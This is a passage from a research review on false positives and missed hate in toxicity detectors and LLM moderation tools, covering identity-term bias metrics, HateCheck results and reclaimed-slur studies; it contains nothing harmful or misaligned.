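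| Metric | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | A low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | mention the group | all others | false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | all others | mention the group | false negatives for the group |

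Suppose two harmless texts about gay people score 0.60 and 0.70, and two toxic ones score 0.90 and 0.95. The subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. Now suppose two toxic texts about other people score 0.65 and 0.80. The BPSN AUC compares each harmless text about gay people with each toxic text about others. One of the four pairs is in the wrong order, with the harmless text at 0.70 and the toxic one at 0.65, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to flag the toxic text at 0.65 will also flag the harmless one at 0.70.

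Borkan and colleagues found an extreme case of this in an early version of Perspective. They tested it on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". For "gay", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.57. A harmless sentence with "gay" therefore got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence with another term about 43% of the time. Testing only sentences about gay people would have missed this problem. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing.

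In a later version, which Jigsaw had retrained to reduce the bias, the BPSN AUC for "gay" rose to 0.84. The *negative average equality gap* for "gay" improved much less, from 0.48 to 0.47. This metric is the probability that a harmless text about the group scores higher than a harmless text about anyone else, minus one half, so the ideal value is 0. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence with another term 97% of the time. The retraining had lowered the scores of harmless sentences with "gay" enough to put them below more of the toxic sentences, but hardly changed their rank among the harmless ones.

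These results roughly match the Wikipedia counts. Borkan and colleagues list the 20 terms with the worst results, and "Muslim" is not among them. "Black" is on the list, but with a BPSN AUC of 0.99. The match isn't exact, since "homosexual" did worse than "gay" even though "homosexual" had the weaker link to toxic comments.

Template sentences are simple, so Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had crowd workers mark the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. The detectors performed worse on these comments than on the templates, and their results varied more between groups. The scores were most skewed towards toxicity for comments about Black people, gay and lesbian people, and Jews. Crowd workers had labelled 28% of the comments about gay and lesbian people toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A group's name can therefore help predict toxicity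 even though most comments that mention the group are harmless.

Mathew and colleagues use the same three AUC metrics for the HateXplain detectors. They combine the results for ten groups into one score per metric, which makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show which group has the most false alarms.

### The first HateCheck results

Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors on HateCheck in 2020 and 2021. Two were BERT models that they had fine-tuned, one on the 24,783 tweets collected with Hatebase terms and the other on the set of about 100,000 tweets. Both datasets also appear in the research on dialect. The other two detectors were commercial, Perspective and Two Hat's moderation tool SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences each detector flagged.

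| Sentences | BERT, Hatebase tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention ("I live with two Muslims.") | 79 | 41 | 16 | 0 |
| Positive mention ("I love immigrants.") | 78 | 47 | 46 | 0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die.") | 87 | 88 | 96 | 4 |
| Abuse of objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower.") | 12 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| All hateful sentences | 76 | 66 | 90 | 9 |

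The first BERT model flagged neutral mentions of a group slightly more often than it flagged hate. It flagged only 12% of the angry sentences about objects, so hostile wording alone rarely triggered it. SiftNinja flagged no neutral or positive mentions, but it missed 91% of the hate. A low false positive rate on identity terms is therefore little evidence of a good detector unless we also know how much hate it misses.

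The way Röttger and colleagues trained the BERT models may have increased the false alarms. Only 5.8% of the posts in the first dataset were hateful, so they gave hateful posts extra weight. If the weights made the two classes count equally, each hateful post would count as much as 16 harmless ones. For a word where 10% of the posts containing it were hateful, those posts would then carry 64% of the weight. Weighting is a common way to train on unbalanced data, but it can lead a model to flag harmless posts because they contain a word only weakly associated with hate.

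Röttger and colleagues also compared groups, using sentences that differ only in the group named. The first BERT model classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Its errors on the sentences about women were mostly missed hate rather than false alarms, since 325 of the 421 sentences for each group are hateful. A detector that labelled every sentence harmless would be right 23% of the time.

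Röttger and colleagues infer that all four detectors are too sensitive to certain keywords. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) used HateCheck to examine whether identity terms are necessary or sufficient for a "hate" verdict. Hate speech targets a protected group by definition, so a good detector may often require a reference to a group before flagging a text, but that reference should never be enough on its own. Balkır and colleagues expected identity terms to be less necessary for detectors trained on "abuse" labels than for those trained on "hate" labels, because abuse can target anyone. They linked high sufficiency of identity terms to errors on HateCheck's neutral and positive statements.

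### When praise doesn't help

Perspective flagged positive statements nearly three times as often as neutral ones. "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" differ only in the verb, so a detector has to weight the verb heavily enough to tell them apart.

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined how a RoBERTa-based detector combines sentiment with group names. The detector's developer had trained it on about 1.8 million Civil Comments posts to predict both toxicity and the groups mentioned, which reduces false alarms on harmless mentions. If group names still dominated in this detector, they would probably also dominate in detectors without such training.

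The researchers used concept activation vectors to shift the detector's internal representations of 1,000 random tweets slightly towards a concept, then counted how many toxicity scores rose. They built the concepts from sentences like "They are [adjective]", with 100 adjectives for each of five levels from very negative to very positive. Very negative adjectives raised the toxicity score for 87% of the tweets on average, and negative ones for 47%. Neutral and positive adjectives raised none, so the detector responded sensibly to these concepts.

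The researchers then replaced "They" with each of the seven groups in HateCheck. Neutral adjectives now raised the toxicity score for every group except women and disabled people. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even very positive adjectives tended to raise the score. A concept built from sentences like "Black people are wonderful" therefore pushed tweets towards the toxic label, though one built from sentences like "They are wonderful" did not. For disabled people, even very negative adjectives failed to raise the score, which would lead to missed abuse rather than false alarms.

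The test doesn't measure whether any rise is large enough to change the verdict, so the detector might still pass "Black people are wonderful." Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried only one sentence pattern. But their result shows that a detector trained to reduce bias can still treat a group's name as a clue to toxicity when the rest of the sentence is friendly.

### The identity-swap study of 2026

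In September 2026, Wang and Song repeated the comparison between identity groups by having four current general-purpose models label the HateCheck sentences and give reasons. Balanced accuracy was 0.966 for DeepSeek Flash, 0.965 for GLM-5.3-Flash, 0.959 for Hy4 Preview and 0.953 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

Even at this level of accuracy, one model seemed to treat Black people differently. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about them, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But those sentences include reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck has for only some groups. Wang and Song therefore turned to the 421 shared templates and computed an *excess error* for each group $g$:

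$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misclassifies template $t$ when it names group $g$ and 0 otherwise. The formula compares each sentence with the average of its six counterparts. Wang and Song applied it separately to the 96 harmless and the 325 hateful templates. If a model flagged five harmless templates when they named Black people and an average of 1.5 when they named another group, the excess would be 3.5 out of 96, or 3.6 percentage points.

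GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which none of the 96 shared templates contain, so the remaining gap comes from at most five sentences. Four models and seven groups give 28 such estimates, and about one of their intervals would exclude zero by chance. The excess is therefore very weak evidence that GLM is more likely to flag an ordinary sentence because it mentions Black people. Wang and Song conclude that most of the apparent differences in false positives come from the make-up of the test.

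Differences in missed hate did remain after the control. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups (interval 5.4 to 11.2). The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax showed no clear difference. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points.

The models' stated reasons also differed. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its label, and Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the models' stated criteria. Still, the contrast shows that these models apply different standards to the same words.

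Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt barely helped, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 applied the definition literally.

MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it (16%). Its explanations mentioned the quotation marks but still cited the quoted words as grounds for flagging. These errors were spread evenly across the groups, so the identity term doesn't seem to have mattered. In 2020, Perspective was wrong on 84% of sentences of this type.

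All four models also made the same 26 mistakes, about ten times the number expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the models flagged abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." These count as false positives in HateCheck, but they come from a broader definition of hate speech, not from oversensitivity to group names.

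The improvement since 2021 is large, but HateCheck may exaggerate it. Its sentences and labels have been public since that year, so the models may have been trained on them. The models can't be relying only on memorized labels, because they miss many of the sentences about women. The sentences are also easy, with an average length of about nine words. A model has many more chances to go wrong on a long post that discusses a group, complains about something else and includes a joke. Wang and Song acknowledge that natural posts are harder, and that all four models come from Chinese companies while the test is in English.

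### Commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five widely used commercial moderation services, using four datasets and five million queries. They found that the services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five flagged too much content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and too much speech that opposes hate. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

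Detectors that rely on vocabulary would be expected to make both errors. They give a high score to a harmless post that names the group, and they can miss a hateful post in coded language because it may contain none of the words that raise the score.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, found a worse failure when they tested nine detectors, mainly on texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups. On texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate and wrongly flagged 508, so only 15% of its flags were right. One of the false alarms began "Gay people are awesome". The other detectors had similar trouble, except a BERT model trained on HateXplain.

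These numbers are questionable. The problem was absent from the original study that Becker and colleagues set out to replicate, and they suspect the thresholds they chose. Their procedure also produced only 486 texts per group, fewer than the 595 that Perspective supposedly flagged. The counts may come from a collection of human-written comments that they also used, or from a mistake in sorting texts by group. Even if the thresholds caused the problem, identity terms may still be part of the explanation. A threshold that was too low for every group would produce more false alarms for texts about gay people only if harmless texts about them scored higher than harmless texts about others, which is the shift that the BPSN AUC measures.

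### Filters and guardrails

Companies also use detectors with language models. Pretraining filters remove unwanted text before training, and guard models, also called guardrails, check prompts and answers during use. When a pretraining filter wrongly flags harmless text about a group, the model has less of that text to learn from, though this doesn't silence anyone directly.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two trained classifiers. The table covers the four systems with the clearest differences and gives the percentage of sentences each one flagged, grouped by the people mentioned.

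| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual vocabulary list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for gender identity. It flagged 5.7% of the sentences about cisgender people and 3.5% of those about transgender people, because it contains no slurs aimed specifically at them.

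Stranisci and colleagues computed these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not the rates for ordinary web text. Even if nine in ten sentences about a group passed every filter, those sentences would not lower the group's rate. The comparison also lacks an identity control, so the sentences about women may differ from those about men in much more than the group they mention.

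Sexual content may account for much of the gap. All three guardrails agreed more closely with the sexual vocabulary list than with the other filters, and several of Stranisci and colleagues' examples are advertisements for sex work. In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But the sexual vocabulary list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, most of which probably came from similar pages.

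Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The students were deciding whether to remove each sentence from training data, not whether it was hateful, so these figures are not false positive rates for hate speech. Stranisci and colleagues also chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. The audit is good evidence that these tools remove a lot of text that people would keep, but weaker evidence that they remove it because it names a group.

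### Do identity terms share a cluster with slurs?

All of this evidence except the sentiment study comes from detectors' outputs. To connect it with slur clusters, researchers would need to know how models represent identity groups internally.

Models may encode groups *linearly*, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers in a text's representation is enough to tell whether the text mentions, say, Muslims. If so, researchers could treat each group as a direction, like the slur direction of Hoeken and colleagues, and measure how much a step along it changes the toxicity score.

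*Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) tested three linear methods for finding sensitive attributes in pre-trained models, with limited success. On the Jigsaw comments, the two methods that learn from labelled examples reached F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.43. The scores dropped to 0.23 and 0.22 when the methods learned the groups from a different dataset, so a direction that picks out a group in one collection of texts may fail in another. Correlations with the true labels were stronger for gender and religion than for race and disability.

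Comparing a linear classifier with a small neural network can help show whether linear methods are too simple. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) made this comparison on eight datasets and a wide range of models. The linear classifier did at least as well in most cases, including with BERT and RoBERTa, though the network tended to do better on the Jigsaw comments. The scores depended far more on the dataset than on the classifier. With BERT, the linear classifier's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 1.00 on a set of handcrafted stereotypes about LGBTQ people and 0.46 on the Jigsaw comments. Inconsistent labels may partly explain the gap.

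Linear methods therefore seem reasonable for studying identity groups, but a direction found in template sentences may not work on real comments. Both studies used pre-trained models and representations of whole texts, so they don't show where a fine-tuned detector represents the word "gay" relative to slurs.

None of these studies tests whether identity terms share a cluster with slurs, or whether sharing one predicts false alarms. Researchers could test both with HateCheck's harmless templates. They would record which cluster each group's name falls into, then check whether the detector flags the same sentence more often when the name in it belongs to a slur cluster. They would have to use a layer below those where the labels leak into every word.

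A match between clusters and false alarms would not show which caused which. In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" was a strong clue to toxicity by itself, so a detector could learn to flag it without connecting it to any slur. If training pushes all such clues in the same direction, "gay" and the slurs could end up in one cluster because each separately predicts the toxic label. Researchers could check this by removing every post with a slur from the training data and fine-tuning again. If the detector still flagged "I am a gay man", the slurs would not be needed to explain the false alarm.

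## False alarms on reclaimed, quoted and other non-abusive slurs

A detector that flags "I am a gay man" has learned a false clue, because the sentence contains no insult. Slurs, however, are real evidence of abuse, so a detector needs other evidence to recognize a harmless use, and that evidence may not be in the post.

### Kinds of non-abusive use

Kurrek and colleagues (2020) proposed a taxonomy of slurs on Reddit that separates derogatory uses from reclaimed ones and from counterspeech, where someone responds to abuse. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, divided uses of LGBTQ slurs more finely, into 12 overlapping kinds. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, kept eight of these as contexts and asked about reclamation separately.

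The example of a slur under discussion is invented. The others follow posts in the two datasets.

| Use | Example | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed | "I wish I had another [slur] coworker" | Whether the author belongs to the group ("another" suggests so) |
| Recalled or quoted | "Homeless man called me a [slur] today" | That someone else said the word |
| Counterspeech | "Stop putting the word [slur] in your edgy show" | That the author objects to the word |
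| Discussed | "When did [slur] become an insult?" | That the sentence is about the word |
| Homonym | "Smoking 20 [slur]s at once is insanity" | That the word also means "cigarette" in British slang |

Philosophers say that a person who quotes a word *mentions* it instead of *using* it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to language technology in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, and concluded that systems do better once they are taught the distinction. The surrounding words, such as "called me a", often show that the writer is only mentioning a word.

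Reclaimed use is harder because the author does use the word. Chance and colleagues distinguish two forms. In *pride* reclamation, the group presents the word as an acceptable name for itself, as many people now do with "queer". In *insular* reclamation, members use the word as a sign of camaraderie but still regard it as unacceptable from outsiders. A detector could learn to allow a word almost everywhere once its pride use is fully established, but for an insular use it would need information about who is speaking.

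Homonyms don't fit the taxonomy well. Some of Chance and colleagues' annotators had trouble labelling posts in which a sexist slur referred to an actual dog. About 12% of the answers for that slur are missing, compared with less than 1% for the n-word.

People may object to a slur even when a post is clearly quoting it. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would want a moderation system to report a post as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would if the author didn't. With the n-word, the answer was 56 percentage points more likely to depend on the author when the post quoted the word than when it discussed identity, after adjusting for other features of the post. With a homophobic slur, the answer was less likely to depend on the author when the post discussed the word than when it discussed identity. Only six people annotated each of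 these slurs, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that many people don't automatically excuse an outsider who quotes the n-word.

### The same words from two authors

Dorn and colleagues measured how much an author's identity affects judgments of slurs. They selected apparently harmless uses of slurs from three million tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and turned these into 109 templates, which they filled with eight LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting texts, with two annotators for each text. Each annotator judged a text twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the targeted group and once assuming that the author did not.

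Annotators labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was in the group and 82.4% when the author was an outsider. The correct label for about two thirds of the texts therefore depends on whether the author is in the group. A detector that receives only the text must give such a text the same label in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them, however well it processes the sentence.

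Texts by group members were more likely to be harmful when the author applied the slur to someone else. Texts by outsiders were less likely to be harmful when the author recalled, quoted or discussed the slur, or used it in counterspeech, though annotators were more often unsure about these texts.

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and the open-source Detoxify, and three general-purpose models of the time (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). On texts by group members, precision never exceeded 0.40, so at least six in ten flags were wrong. The two toxicity classifiers also missed more than half of the texts that annotators considered harmful when written by an outsider. These results probably overstate the usual error rate, because they built the templates for the texts from tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic.

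They report the worst performance on 464 texts whose wording makes it clear that the author belongs to the group, for example by saying "some of us". The best F1 score for harmful texts in this set was 0.24. They conclude that the models fail to use such cues, but the scores are also low because so few of the texts were harmful. The published recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. When harmful texts are this rare, even a moderate false positive rate makes precision and F1 low. GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the 15 with a precision of 0.05, so it must have flagged around 280 texts, including roughly 60% of the harmless ones. By a similar estimate, it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless texts in the full set. It therefore seems to have flagged harmless texts less often when the author's membership was clear.

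Telling the models who wrote the text raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39 but hardly changed the scores of LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When the models were also given four worked examples explaining step by step how the author's identity affects the verdict, GPT-3.5 rose to 0.47 and LLaMA 2 from 0.31 to 0.53, but Mistral fell to 0.30. At least some models could use information about the author when given examples of how to apply it.

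Because Dorn and colleagues used different slurs in the same templates, they could also estimate how much the choice of slur affected the scores. It explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19% of the variation in the general-purpose models' scores when the prompt gave no information about the author. That share fell as the prompt gave more information. The models apparently treated some slurs as worse than others, and this affected their scores most when the prompt said little about the author.

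### Queer slang

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (*SLAyiNG*, 2025) used real sentences instead of templates. They collected examples of more than 500 queer slang terms from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, and kept 3,405 sentences that annotators judged harmless, so any toxic label on these is a false positive. A small classifier used to filter Dolma, an open dataset for pre-training language models, flagged 7.81% of them. A BERT-type detector trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written implicit hate, flagged 31.16%.

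The Dolma classifier looks much better on false alarms, but it misses more harmful text. On a separate set of 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences, it caught 29% of the harmful ones, while the ToxiGen detector caught 80%.

The sources describe only about 15% of the terms as slurs or potentially offensive, so neither rate is a false positive rate for slurs. Sentences with reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some ordinary drag slang, such as "throw shade" and "drag family", scored as high. "Drag family" contains no slur, so a detector that flags it makes the same kind of mistake as one that flags "gay". Veloso and colleagues point out that much drag slang comes from African American and Latine communities.

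The sentences are also relatively clear cases. Veloso and colleagues left 121 examples out of the public dataset because they seemed to come from group members but might have been harmful. Detectors would probably do worse on the omitted examples, although the correct labels are less obvious.

### How far group members disagree

Chance and colleagues built the IYKYK corpus, published in April 2026, to find out whether members of a targeted group agree about such posts. It contains 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur (the "f-word") and a sexist one (the "b-word"). Only people from the targeted group annotated each set, with six annotators each for the n-word and the f-word and nine for the b-word.

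The percentages below show how often annotators said they would want a moderation system to report a post. They come from the published counts and leave out missing answers. The last column gives agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on whether the slur was reclaimed.

| Slur | Report if the author is in the group | Report if the author is an outsider | Agreement on reclaimed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 24% | 54% | −0.03 |
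| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.10 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.21 |

Annotators' judgments again depended heavily on who they imagined had written the post, especially for the n-word. But even when they imagined an outsider as the author, they would have left nearly half of the posts alone, so they did not treat a slur alone as sufficient evidence of hate speech. The percentages depend on the sample, because the researchers picked posts that Detoxify had scored either very high or very low.

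Annotators agreed very little on whether a slur was reclaimed. For the n-word, their agreement was no better than chance. All the annotators assigned to a slur gave the same answer for only 11% to 13% of posts. They agreed somewhat more on whether a use was derogatory, but the agreement scores were still low, at 0.19 to 0.33.

Dorn and colleagues found much higher agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 for texts by group members. They gave their annotators an 11-point definition of harm. Chance and colleagues offered no training and asked annotators to classify the kind of reclamation, which some found hard to imagine in a given post. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the questions annotators were asked.

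Interviews with seven annotators suggest that part of it is real. One trans annotator didn't consider the f-word theirs to reclaim, because they associated its reclaimed use with cisgender gay men. So being "in the group" isn't yes-or-no, even for a slur that people use against the whole LGBTQ community. Another annotator distinguished two forms of the n-word, one that people often reclaim and one that more strongly signals malice.

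Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For posts with the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined that the author belonged to the targeted group and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. None of these posts scored below 0.40. In effect, Perspective scored them as if outsiders had written them. One of the largest gaps was for a post exclaiming that someone had "DOUBLED DOWN", which used the in-group form of the n-word as an ordinary word for that person.

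The comparison assumes that Perspective's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, which Chance and colleagues did not test. If Perspective scored everything too high, its scores would look closer to the stricter judgments about outsiders. But for the b-word, its scores were slightly closer to the more lenient judgments about group members (0.18 against 0.22), so general inflation can't be the whole explanation.

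### An audit of Perspective's possible successors

Chance and Chang used the same 300 posts to test eight systems of the kinds that may replace Perspective, with Perspective as the older baseline. The systems had to decide whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), and four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), most of them related to one of the general-purpose models.

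Chance and Chang took the majority view of the annotators as the correct answer and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each chooses each label.

WildGuard shows how kappa works. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed, or roughly 177. WildGuard flagged every one of them. Its accuracy was 0.37, so it must have been right about roughly 111 of the 123 derogatory posts. It thus chose "derogatory" for 96% of all posts, and the annotators did so for 41%. Two people who labelled at random at those rates would agree on about 41.7% of posts, which gives

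$$\kappa=\frac{0.37-0.417}{1-0.417}\approx-0.08$$

The value is negative because WildGuard flagged reclaimed posts slightly more often than derogatory ones.

The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and were highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly all were negative, and the best, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. Purpose-built moderation systems as a class did no better or worse than general-purpose models. Perspective was near the bottom, which Chance and Chang take as a sign that newer systems benefit from using context.

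Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than this, and only with a longer prompt.

Chance and Chang note that the systems do worst on language reclaimed in Black communities, and they suspect that AI systems reflect existing social hierarchies. Another possible explanation is that the annotators disagreed with each other. Their agreement about reclaimed use of the n-word was −0.03, so the majority label for many posts may depend on which six people took part. No system can reliably match a label that is close to random. Chance and Chang don't report the kappa between a single annotator and the majority of the others, which would show what score to expect from a person.

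Labelling errors are less likely to explain the false alarms. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, so relabelling a few would barely change its result. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, usually under the category "hate". Its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race, and Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use doesn't fit this definition.

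Chance and Chang tested some of the systems on a task their developers never designed them for. WildGuard checks whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful, but they ran it on tweets and counted each "harmful" verdict as "derogatory". They did the same with Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" verdicts, although a post can be unsafe for reasons unrelated to the slur. The results show what might happen if a platform used these tools on social media posts, but not how well the tools do their intended job. The audit also describes Omni-Moderation as a system that returns scores, yet reports labels and written reasons from it, with little explanation of how they were produced.

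The models also all date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the general-purpose ones are small. Current models may do better, but in Wang and Song's comparison of identity groups, reclaimed slurs still caused most of one current model's false alarms about Black people.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

If a system takes its policy from a prompt, a platform can in principle correct it by writing a better prompt. Chance and Chang tested this on the systems that accept a prompt by adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory", a method they call *steering*. ShieldGemma works from a policy instead of task instructions, so they stated in its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. They couldn't steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard this way.

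Steering moved GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma closer to the annotators' judgments, but moved Llama 3.1 and WildLlama further away. ShieldGemma gained the most. Its F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

ShieldGemma doesn't seem to have become much better at telling reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. The new statement lowered its average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts that had scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Since most posts in the corpus are reclaimed and ShieldGemma had flagged too many of them, almost any general drop in scores would have raised its F1.

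In fact, a system that called all 300 posts reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2\times0.59\times1}{0.59+1}\approx0.74$$

That is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score, and such a system would never catch any abuse.

The larger drop for reclaimed posts may not mean that the statement helped ShieldGemma distinguish them from derogatory ones, because the pattern differs by slur. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal (0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones), and for the b-word, derogatory posts dropped more. Annotators labelled the n-word reclaimed about twice as often as the b-word, so the overall figure for reclaimed posts gives more weight to the n-word, whose scores fell furthest. This could explain part of the difference.

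Besides definitions, the longer prompt gave the general-purpose models an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. The annotators had received the same instruction, but the short prompt left it out, so it set the models a different task from the annotators'. Some of the improvement in GPT-4o and Gemma 2 may come from this assumption, and testing a prompt with the assumption but no definitions would show how much.

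Chance and Chang also examined the models' explanations. After steering, words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared in explanations of both labels. "Reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that the models repeat the definitions without using them to tell the two uses apart. The word counts only weakly support this, because a model that correctly explains why a post is derogatory may well write that the slur is "not used in a reclamatory way". The method can't detect the "not", a problem Chance and Chang acknowledge for the word "positive".

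The models also had to choose which of the eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm or discussion of the slur, best described each post. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, but WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5% because it began to assign nearly every post to one of three contexts. The annotators agreed little about these contexts (agreement scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.22), so even a perfect reader would probably score well below 100%.

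### Learning from examples of reclaimed use

Researchers can also train a model on examples labelled as reclaimed or not reclaimed. Nineteen teams did so, or tried related methods, in MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition at the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English that contain LGBTQ-related terms. Five annotators judged whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided the label.

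The last column of the table shows the results of one team, which used the same text-only method in all three languages (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026, *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*).

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotator agreement (alpha) | F1 on reclaimed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.31 |

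The system did best where annotators agreed most. Reclaimed posts are also rarest in English, which lowers F1 there, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from unclear labels. But some of the English labels are odd. In one post that Ferrando and colleagues print as an example of reclaimed use, the writer says they use a transphobic slur only when working on their cars, where it is short for "transmission". That word is a homonym of the slur, so this isn't reclaimed use.

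Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, used a simple model, a logistic regression on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. It came second among the text-only entries in Italian, with a macro F1 of 0.896 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes). On the team's own validation set, it beat a fine-tuned Italian BERT. It also far outperformed a small general-purpose model that the team prompted without any training, which labelled 216 of 218 posts as reclaimed.

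Crescenzi and colleagues conclude that reclaimed use in Italian posts depends heavily on explicit vocabulary. A detector that works mainly from words can therefore identify reclaimed use well if it is trained on labelled examples and takes the surrounding words into account. The false alarms described earlier may come more from a lack of such examples in training than from the reliance on vocabulary.

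The way Ferrando and colleagues chose the posts may have made this easier. They searched for slurs and related terms, then favoured posts that also contained words such as "pride" or "rainbow". People who reclaim a slur without using such words are probably under-represented.

The task also doesn't separate abuse from other uses. A post counts as "not reclaimed" whether it attacks someone or only recalls an attack. In one Spanish example, the poster complains that people in an LGBTQ parade shouted a slur at him. A moderation system that removed everything outside the reclaimed class would remove that complaint.

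### What author information contributed

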